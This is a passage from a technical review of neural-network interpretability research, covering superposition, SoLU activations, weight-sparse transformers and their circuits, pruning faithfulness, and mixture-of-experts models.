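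Several experiments could distinguish these explanations. The first would replace LayerNorm with a single learned number that multiplies every SoLU output. This would correct the overall scale but keep spread-out features small compared with single-neuron features. If performance recovered, easier training would probably be enough to explain the original result. The second would test whether the extra LayerNorm improves an ordinary GeLU model, using the 16-layer model with LayerNorm but no SoLU as the control. The third would train SoLU networks on a toy task with more neurons than features. If SoLU still hurt performance there and LayerNorm still repaired it, the same pattern in language models would be weak evidence of superposition.

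The left/right neuron is some evidence that LayerNorm brings hidden features back, but it doesn't show that later layers use them. When all activations on a token are small, LayerNorm enlarges everything, including noise. To show that the weak activations matter, someone would have to remove them and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of model using a method called stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trainable linear layer. If the combined model predicts text well, the early layers probably provide the information the later ones use. The models were small, with three and four layers, and the larger had 13 million parameters.

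Brown and colleagues found that feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a hidden layer can represent, even though the two kinds of model perform about equally well on ordinary tests. If so, LayerNorm may not restore everything that SoLU suppresses.

Brown and colleagues also stitched models to identical copies of themselves to see how much of the loss came from training the linear layer. SoLU models were easier to stitch to themselves than GeLU models. Both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU stitched to GeLU, so difficulty in training the linear layer can't fully explain their loss. But it could still explain the difference between the two, because later layers from a SoLU model may be easier to attach to. They also caution that the result may not hold in much larger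 models.

LayerNorm probably allows some superposition, since the algebra shows how it can and the left/right neuron looks as one would expect if it did. But we can't tell from the experiments how much of the recovered performance depends on superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even if SoLU had removed superposition, the neurons might have stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues tried increasingly sparse activations, up to models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, because features can't overlap if only one neuron is active, but many neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

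Their explanation concerns cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Suppose text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly when the neuron is on. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, and the model then splits its prediction equally between three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss is therefore ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although A and B may have nothing in common.

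The advantage can be much larger with more features. With a thousand equally common features, a neuron that responds to only one of them lowers the loss by about 0.008, while a neuron that responds to any 500 of them lowers it by 0.69. Information theory would predict this, since an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time.

The same thing happens with several neurons if only one can be active at a time. With eight features and four neurons, giving each neuron two features leads to a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If three neurons represent one feature each, the fourth has to represent the other five, and the loss is ⅝ ln 5, or about 1.01. The arrangement with the lower loss therefore makes every neuron polysemantic, even though the layer is as sparse as possible.

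Squared error behaves differently. Suppose that a single neuron responds to k of n equally common features and that the model must output 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. The best guess among k equally likely tokens has a squared error of 1 − 1/k. Averaging over the cases where the neuron is on and off gives

(k/n)(1 − 1/k) + ((n − k)/n)(1 − 1/(n − k)) = (n − 2)/n

which doesn't depend on k. Training then has no reason to prefer a polysemantic neuron, and unequal importance can favour a monosemantic one. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues uses squared error, so its success in producing monosemantic neurons is a poor guide to language models. Sparse autoencoders also use squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues could consistently use them after giving up on sparse architectures.

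Their conclusion that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic goes further than their example supports, because the example has too few neurons. With four neurons for the four features, a monosemantic network has zero loss, and mixing features can't improve on that. The argument shows that sparse activations aren't enough when features outnumber neurons. It doesn't rule out a monosemantic network that is much wider, although training might not find that solution. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) attributes the polysemantic neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' result to the random starting weights.

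### SoLU in small vision networks

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU to try to prevent superposition in small image classifiers. They measured how much accuracy fell to find out which classifiers depend on superposition.

The networks consist of bottleneck blocks, which expand or shrink the number of channels. Channels are the separate maps a network computes from an image. Hollard and colleagues put several types of block into the same overall network. They added a SoLU followed by a LayerNorm just before each block's output joins the residual stream. They also varied the normalisation inside the blocks. Batch norm adjusts each channel using statistics from many images, while LayerNorm uses only the current image.

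| Type of block | Normalisation in the block | Fall in accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Batch norm | Nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | LayerNorm | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | Batch norm | 42% |
| Sandglass | LayerNorm | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch norm | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | LayerNorm | 1% |

Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Hollard and colleagues conclude that MobileNetV2 and V3 depend on interference and therefore perform poorly at very small sizes. They then designed a new block similar to those that SoLU barely affected. On ImageNet, it matched MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes and did better than V2 and V3 as the networks grew, though its operations require a lot of computation.

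The new block is a useful result, but the experiments don't show that it works because it has less superposition. The added module includes a LayerNorm, so it lets spread-out features through, as in the language models. The module also prevents the block from producing strongly negative values before the LayerNorm, because x·exp(x) is never below −0.37. Some blocks may be harder to train with this restriction. The large effect of the normalisation method would also fit this explanation.

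Hollard and colleagues measured overlap by comparing the directions of different channels' maps, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. But this compares the network's neurons, not its true features, which nobody knows. Two channels with similar maps may both represent the same feature, which is redundancy rather than superposition, and two with perpendicular maps may each represent several features. By this measure, adding SoLU to MobileNetV3 made its channels overlap more. So either adding SoLU failed to reduce superposition in that network, or the measure doesn't track superposition. Either way, we can't use the fall in accuracy to judge how much the network needs superposition.

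### Where overlap can move

Barez and colleagues take the SoLU result as a sign that constraints on one part of a network may not remove the incentive to superpose features, and as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse. The toy models also show how easily training gets around a local constraint. In one, Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a ReLU that the task didn't require. When the layer had biases, training made them all positive, so the ReLU had no effect. Without biases, a network with enough features simulated a bias by averaging over many features.

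A new activation function can hide superposition in small activations within the same layer. These activations matter if a LayerNorm enlarges them, as after SoLU, or if later layers have large weights, as in the absolute-value network.

Superposition can also remain in the residual stream, because SoLU acts only inside the MLP layers. If a model had 64 layers, 16,384 neurons per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096, one feature per neuron would mean 256 features for each dimension of the stream.

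Attention heads don't use the MLP's activation function. The vectors they compare and copy have no privileged basis, and Bricken and colleagues suggest decomposing them the same way as MLP activations.

A feature could also be spread over several layers, each contributing a small part of it. Someone who examined the layers one at a time might find only weak, confusing activity in each, even though their sum in the residual stream was clear.

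Finally, overlap can occur in the weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses the term circuit superposition for subnetworks that share parameters. In the original toy model, each weight belongs to a single feature's circuit. So the paper trains a similar network, with ten inputs and five hidden units, to output different mixtures of its inputs, which forces the circuits to share weights. Even a complete list of features might not be enough to separate such circuits.

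### What a test for hidden features has to measure

One neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that demonstrating it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. Showing that superposition is absent is harder still, because it requires accounting for everything the layer does, not just finding that a high share of its neurons are interpretable.

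To run a useful test, a tester would first describe what each neuron represents at every level of activation. The tester would then keep the activity that the descriptions explain, replace the rest with its average, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In a SoLU model, it would be best to make this replacement after the LayerNorm, because the LayerNorm would rescale whatever was left if weak activations were removed before it, and the result would mix the effects of removal and rescaling. The tester would also have to examine the residual stream and the attention heads, since superposition may have moved there.

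The average loss isn't sensitive enough to detect rare hidden features. If a hidden feature matters on one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5, removing it raises the average loss by 0.000005. Elhage and colleagues treated differences of about 0.01 between their models as probably noise, and a model would have to lose 2,000 such features to produce a difference that large. A test for rare features therefore needs text in which they occur often, but to find that text someone must already suspect what the features are.

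One way around this is to plant features in a language model and check whether the test finds them. The tester could train the model on text containing thousands of invented facts, each at a known frequency, and would then have at least a partial list of features to look for. This would bring the model closer to the toy models in which Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition exactly. If the test missed planted facts at a certain frequency, it couldn't rule out natural features that were equally rare.

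## Whether sparse weights remove superposition, and at what cost

SoLU limited only the activations inside the MLP layers, so superposition could move to the residual stream or the attention heads. Setting most of a network's weights to zero constrains all of these places at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported on small language models built this way. For each of several simple behaviours, they looked for the circuit, meaning the subset of parts and connections that produces it. Some of these circuits are small enough to draw in full. But concepts still overlap to some extent, and the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability.

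### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of width 2,048 and a design close to that of GPT-2, and all of them were trained on Python code. Each network starts dense, and after every update the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can still come back, because the program keeps computing updates for every weight. Training can therefore determine which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed a random pattern in advance. The program also limits activations, though less strictly, by keeping only the largest quarter of the values nonzero wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back.

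A limit on neurons encourages features to overlap, but a limit on nonzero weights should discourage it, because spreading a feature out takes more weights. If a feature occupies one residual channel (a single entry of the residual stream), a neuron can read it with one weight. If the feature is spread over ten channels, every neuron that reads it accurately may need ten weights, and so may every neuron that writes it. A dense network has those weights anyway, but in a sparse network they leave fewer nonzero weights for other features. The two designs for computing ANDs showed the same difference, since sharing neurons reduced their number but required far more nonzero weights to read off every pair.

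Sparse weights also give the residual stream special axes, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones, so the model must use the existing axes. Gao and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the average, so that a value of zero stays zero.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the main idea as training networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. Gao and colleagues' results support this, since making a model wider without adding nonzero weights lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. One reason may be that the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Specifying which L of N weights are nonzero takes on the order of L·log N bits, so a wider network can express more with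 the same L. Making a model sparser at a fixed width also shrank its circuits, but raised its loss.

Sparse activations can help even when the weights are dense. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports highly monosemantic neurons in a language model whose MLP layers keep only their largest activations. It also reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Bricken and colleagues had found that many neurons stayed polysemantic under a similar limit on activations, and a difference in width may partly explain this.

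### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The program adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that stay on. It computes the output with hard on/off switches, but because these have no useful gradient,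 it replaces them with a smooth curve when it computes the gradient. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. For each model and task, an automatic search ran the pruning 256 times with different settings.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, the model did badly on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

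Part of the 16-fold difference may arise because Gao and colleagues measure circuit size by counting edges. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that could be connected is connected, so a dense circuit would have more edges than a sparse one even if both had the same number of nodes.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It starts from the token that opens the string, which in this task is either `("` or `('`. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either token, and another tells them apart, with a positive value for the double quotation mark and a negative value for the single one.

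An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token in the text so far, and a query for the current token. It gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with the product of the query and that token's key, scales the weights to add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant.

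Suppose there are 20 tokens, the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 6. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 95.5%, of the attention weight. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs about 0.955 or −0.955, and the model uses the sign to choose which mark closes the string.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on ordinary training text. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, about a sixth of the rise from removing the query altogether, so the constant is a good but inexact approximation. The node that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because its pattern was so clear, and other nodes have less clear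 patterns.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. This would be valuable for safety, because the most worrying behaviours may be ones that nobody thought to test.

Counting brackets is harder, because the model has to close a list with ] or ]] depending on whether the list is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket marks the token in three residual channels. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token and so computes the average of this mark over the text so far. A second head uses that average as its query and has an attention sink, which absorbs attention that would otherwise go to tokens. This head makes ]] more likely only when the average is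 high enough to overcome the sink.

This circuit uses six channels, but they have 283 connections to the rest of the network. To keep the description this short, Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses seven channels with 100 connections and may also be difficult to trace. Gao and colleagues picked these three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day to interpret.

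The bracket circuit also predicts that the full model will mistake long nested lists for short flat ones, because the circuit takes an average, and two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The full model does close long nested lists incorrectly. An unmatched bracket in a comment can also make it close a flat list with ]]. I find these mistakes more convincing evidence for the circuit than its small size, because they occur in the unpruned model and so can't be a side effect of pruning. The attack also works on dense models of similar ability, which may count brackets in a similar way, although different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

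### What still overlaps

In the more complicated circuits, a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A small amount of superposition across a few nodes may be fundamentally advantageous, in which case training will keep producing it. Or the models may be too narrow, since their widths are in the thousands while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. One could test this by making the models much wider without adding nonzero weights. The spreading should gradually disappear if width is the problem, but level off above zero if some superposition is advantageous.

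Circuit size is a poor measure of how much superposition is left, because a circuit pruned for one task leaves out everything else its nodes do. In the string circuit, the other 32 connections might use the same information about quotation marks for other purposes, or they might be unrelated to quotation marks.

Gao and colleagues checked for one kind of hidden overlap, in which a feature is spread across layers. Two attention layers write to the channel that stores the average for bracket counting. Replacing the second layer's contribution with a linear function of the first layer's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. The second layer therefore mostly repeats the first, which is redundancy rather than superposition.

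Sparser weights may also make individual nodes more complicated. A node is easiest to explain if it is on or off and its exact strength doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of only two values and measured how much the task loss rose. The results were noisy, but the loss tended to rise less in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights, and more in sparser models of the same width. Circuits in sparser models may therefore be smaller partly because each node carries more information. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel distinguishes three levels of nesting.

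### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Early in 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the study with models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held. Sparse models used smaller circuits than a dense model to choose a pronoun that matches a name, and to do a harder version of the task with two names. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models can't be entirely a result of counting edges.

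The researcher then checked whether the circuits show what the full model does, starting with a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of a pronoun. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

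Nodes also changed roles in circuits for real tasks. One node responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the full one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name before the pronoun. The pruned version attended equally to every token, and still worked because the only values left in the circuit were those that responded to names.

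The two-name task shows how misleading this can be. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The researcher pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can do well on these by ignoring the first name and choosing the gender opposite to the second. The full model, with a width of 3,072, can't be relying on that shortcut, because it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, compared with 89% otherwise. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

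LayerNorm is part of the explanation, as it was for SoLU. Deleting nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the final LayerNorm then scales up what is left, so nodes with a weak effect in the full model can determine the output of the pruned one. When the researcher kept LayerNorm's scaling the same as in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Keeping the scaling the same also improved the results on same-gender sentences for the wider model but worsened them for a narrower one.

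As the researcher stresses, these results are evidence against the pruning method and show little about sparse training itself, since a sparse model could have clean circuits that a bad method fails to find. The results also apply only partly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using zero usually gave much smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that using the average would have been more faithful, although it takes about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

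Gao and colleagues ablated the circuit in the full model. That test would expose the nonsense circuit, because the full model can't do the nonsense task and so can't get worse at it. But the test might miss a node that matters in the full model for a different reason. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces deleted nodes with values they take on other inputs. So the tests support the string and bracket circuits fairly well. The 16-fold figure is less certain because it depends on automatic pruning of all 20 tasks, and someone should repeat the comparison with a more faithful method.

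### Reading one weight at a time

Studying what each weight does across all kinds of text avoids both pruning and hand-picked tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on samples of nonzero weights from MLP layers. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which generated about 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.

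To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. A good rule has a recovery close to 1, and the same quantity computed with the weight kept only where the rule doesn't apply should be close to 0. A weight counted as interpretable if the first number was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, a rule that always applies would pass.

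For example, removing one weight from OpenAI's sparse model raised the loss by 0.00042. Keeping the weight only at the words "import" and "from" eliminated the entire increase.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each rule on text that wasn't in the language model's training data. They used the story models from the replication, OpenAI's sparse code model, and the ordinary language model Pythia-70m.

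| Model | Interpretable on one new sample | Reliably interpretable on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 ICML abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those figures match the single-sample column. The ten-sample column is a better guide because many of the dense models' apparent successes depended on the choice of sample.

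The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. But a dense network spreads its computation across many more weights, so each weight's effect is smaller and harder to measure. This can't fully explain the sparse models' advantage, because they also did better among weights with similar effects.

Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the stricter test. Some may have a clear role that a short function can't describe, because these functions use only nearby tokens and can't express something like "this word refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but didn't change how the four models ranked. Even a weight that passes isn't fully understood, because the test shows when the weight matters but not what it computes.

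Studying a neuron's weights can also show that it does several things. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers in general, but the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. A single label for the neuron would hide these distinctions.

### What the zeros cost

The 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty applies to both training and running the models, and is partly due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which can take advantage of scattered zeros. The pattern with two zeros in every four weights gave less than its theoretical twofold speedup. Training also wastes compute because the program calculates an update for every weight, then sets nearly all of them back to zero. Gao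 and colleagues expect large improvements, but argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense blocks, even on specialised chips, because the wiring that sends each weight to the right place takes up space.

Sparse networks may use their nonzero weights well despite the penalty. If a chip runs no faster when weights are zero, a sparse model takes as much compute as a dense model with the same total number of weights. Suppose one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A 1,000-fold penalty would then mean that the sparse model is as good as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, and a 100-fold penalty would mean that it is as good as a dense model with ten times as many. If one weight in 100 were nonzero, the equally good dense model would have a tenth as many nonzero weights under a 1,000-fold penalty and the same number under a 100-fold penalty. Gao and colleagues don't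 say which penalty goes with which level of sparsity, so we can't tell whether sparsity makes each nonzero weight more or less useful.

A network without superposition might need many more nonzero weights than a dense one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note by researchers at Anthropic, studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and approximates the layer using sparsely active features. They then wrote every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs as a separate weight, for a total of about 331 million.

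Many of these connections are only side effects of overlap. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But that still leaves 50 to 100 million connections, or 17 to 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. This is evidence against the idea that a network without superposition could match a dense one with no more nonzero weights, but it isn't conclusive, because all of those connections come from a few million numbers, and a network trained to be sparse could develop a different structure. The researchers also suspect that better features would need fewer connections.

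Size is another limit. Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models this way. The goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. With the present penalty, running a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would take as much compute as running a dense model with 17.5 to 175 trillion parameters.

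### Sparse counterparts of dense models

Because dense models are much more efficient, researchers would like to extract sparse circuits from them. Deleting weights after training doesn't seem to be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer made its circuits slightly larger. In one comparison, circuits in the dense model contained 19.8% of the nodes, and removing 70% of the weights raised this by about one percentage point.

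*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had more success by rewriting the weights. They approximated each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices, which places a row of new units between the input and the output, each with a few connections on either side. They did this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 model and then trained the remaining nonzero weights a little further. The rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model of the same size trained to be sparse from the start. The method used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training the other model. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of broadly similar size, and on the other two, only the rewritten model gave circuits that passed the test of necessity.

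That comparison leaves out the text GPT-2 was originally trained on, which is reasonable only if the dense model already exists. About a third of these models' weights were nonzero, compared with a thousandth in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each new unit is monosemantic, so the method makes connections easier to trace but may not separate the features.

Gao and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model that had already been trained. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, where one model processes the text up to some layer and the other does the rest.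 A four-layer model has eight translation points, so a run could be divided between the two models in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but training uses only runs that switch models once.

A researcher can then change a node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Gao and colleagues used a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. For a double-quoted string, they worked out how the channel would differ if the string were single-quoted, then applied the translated difference to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second experiment, they changed a channel that detects lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while", which should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to output a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

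These results are very preliminary and cover two hand-picked channels and one small dense model. The translated directions affect the dense model's output, but a linear probe can sometimes find a direction that does the same. The results also don't show that the dense model computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse circuit.

Work on attention gives some reason to doubt that a sparse model computes the same way as the dense model it is bridged to. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training existing models further to make their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the attention patterns that mattered before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent, because the training had reorganised the computation. Bridges somewhat constrain the sparse model to stay close to the dense one, because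 the hybrid runs have to work, but two models can agree at every translation point and still compute differently in between.

Training a sparse model to match a frontier model on all kinds of text would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of important cases, such as deception or refusals. This would cost much less, but the sparse model might learn a shortcut that works only on those cases, as many of the pruned circuits did on sentences with one male and one female name.

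## Whether experts, codebooks and built-in concepts remove superposition

Current chips handle scattered zero weights slowly, but they can easily skip a whole block of neurons. Mixtures of experts take advantage of this by dividing an MLP layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and running only a few of them on each token. Many current language models use this design because it saves compute. If it also reduced superposition, developers would get more readable networks without giving anything up.

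### How routing makes a layer wider

A small component called the router determines which experts run. It multiplies the token's residual-stream vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. It then keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and its weight ωⱼ is zero for every expert that doesn't run.

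Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide MLP with few active neurons. If a layer has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and runs two of them on each token, at least 12,288 of its 16,384 neurons are zero on any token, and it takes about as much compute as an ordinary layer with 4,096 neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought one neuron per feature might be practical in this kind of design.

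Routing doesn't stop features from overlapping, though. They can overlap inside an expert just as they can in any small MLP. All the experts also write to the same residual stream, where their outputs can overlap. The router reads from that stream too, so interference could send a token to the wrong expert.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the 2022 toy model to mixtures. Each expert is a small version of the original network, with m dimensions. Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension:

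(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of expert e's feature directions, which is roughly the number of features the expert represents. pₑ is how often the expert runs. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

One experiment compared a dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to three mixtures of experts with the same total number of dimensions: four experts of five dimensions, ten of two, and twenty of one. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the experts became smaller and more numerous. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

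Small experts may have less superposition because they have less room for it. A one-dimensional expert has only two directions, so a third feature must share a direction with one of the others. A 20-dimensional space has many nearly perpendicular directions. Splitting the space into small experts would therefore discourage superposition even if the routing were useless, and would also raise the loss.

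The measure also has a problem, because the paper describes pₑ in two inconsistent ways. If pₑ is the probability that an expert runs, the values add up to k, and dividing by k is correct. If pₑ is the expert's average weight, the values add up to 1, and dividing by k makes the mixture with five active experts look five times less superposed than it is.

The share of active experts stayed between 20% and 25% in these mixtures. To see what happens when the share falls, Chaudhari and colleagues used much smaller networks with two or three features. They kept one expert active and raised the total from one to at most three. The dense networks switched abruptly between solutions, as in the original toy model. In the mixtures, these changes were more gradual, and most experts had less overlap. But every added expert was full-sized, so the mixtures also had more dimensions in total. For example,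 two one-dimensional experts together have one dimension for each feature in the two-feature task. The experiment can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the extra dimensions.

A larger test, with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, suggests that experts don't become monosemantic on their own. With ordinary random initialization, each expert represented an average of 0.7 features without overlap, and 46% of the experts represented none that way. Initializing the router so that each expert received its own group of features raised the average only to 1.0.

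Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture without superposition, which has one expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features, five of them active at a time, this requires about 75 million experts, and each feature appears in 3.8 million of them.

They caution that their results may not carry over to language models, which have attention, correlated features and more complicated routing. The toy router also reads the complete list of features before anything compresses it, whereas a language model's router reads the residual stream, where the features probably already overlap.

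### Experts in trained models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language models by comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense models from the open OLMo family. It trains probes to detect a concept from the activations of only a few neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe that reads only one should do poorly. In the mixtures, single-neuron probes often did almost as well as larger ones, while in the dense models they did much worse. The paper interprets this as evidence that routing reduces superposition.

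The result is good evidence that more concepts have a neuron that tracks them closely. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because a neuron can score well on one concept while also responding to others. For example, a neuron that detects legal text could also respond to a rare chemical name and still score well as a detector of legal text. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to have more neurons in total, so there may be more candidates to choose from when picking the best neuron for each concept.

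*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tests experts in image classifiers by setting one expert's weights to zero and recording which classes lose accuracy. If the expert is perfectly specialised, only one class is affected. Experts became more specialised as their number increased. The test treats each class as a concept, so it can't detect an expert that mixes several features of the same class.

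### Many small experts, or sparse ones

With only eight experts, each one has to deal with many unrelated subjects. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, used 262,144 experts in every layer instead. Storing that many separately takes a lot of memory. They calculate that a million experts with one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a width of 2,048. Monet therefore builds its experts from shared parts. In one of its two versions, there are 512 possible input halves and 512 possible output halves, and each pair of halves counts as an expert:

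Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where σ is the activation function, and bᵢ and cⱼ are biases.

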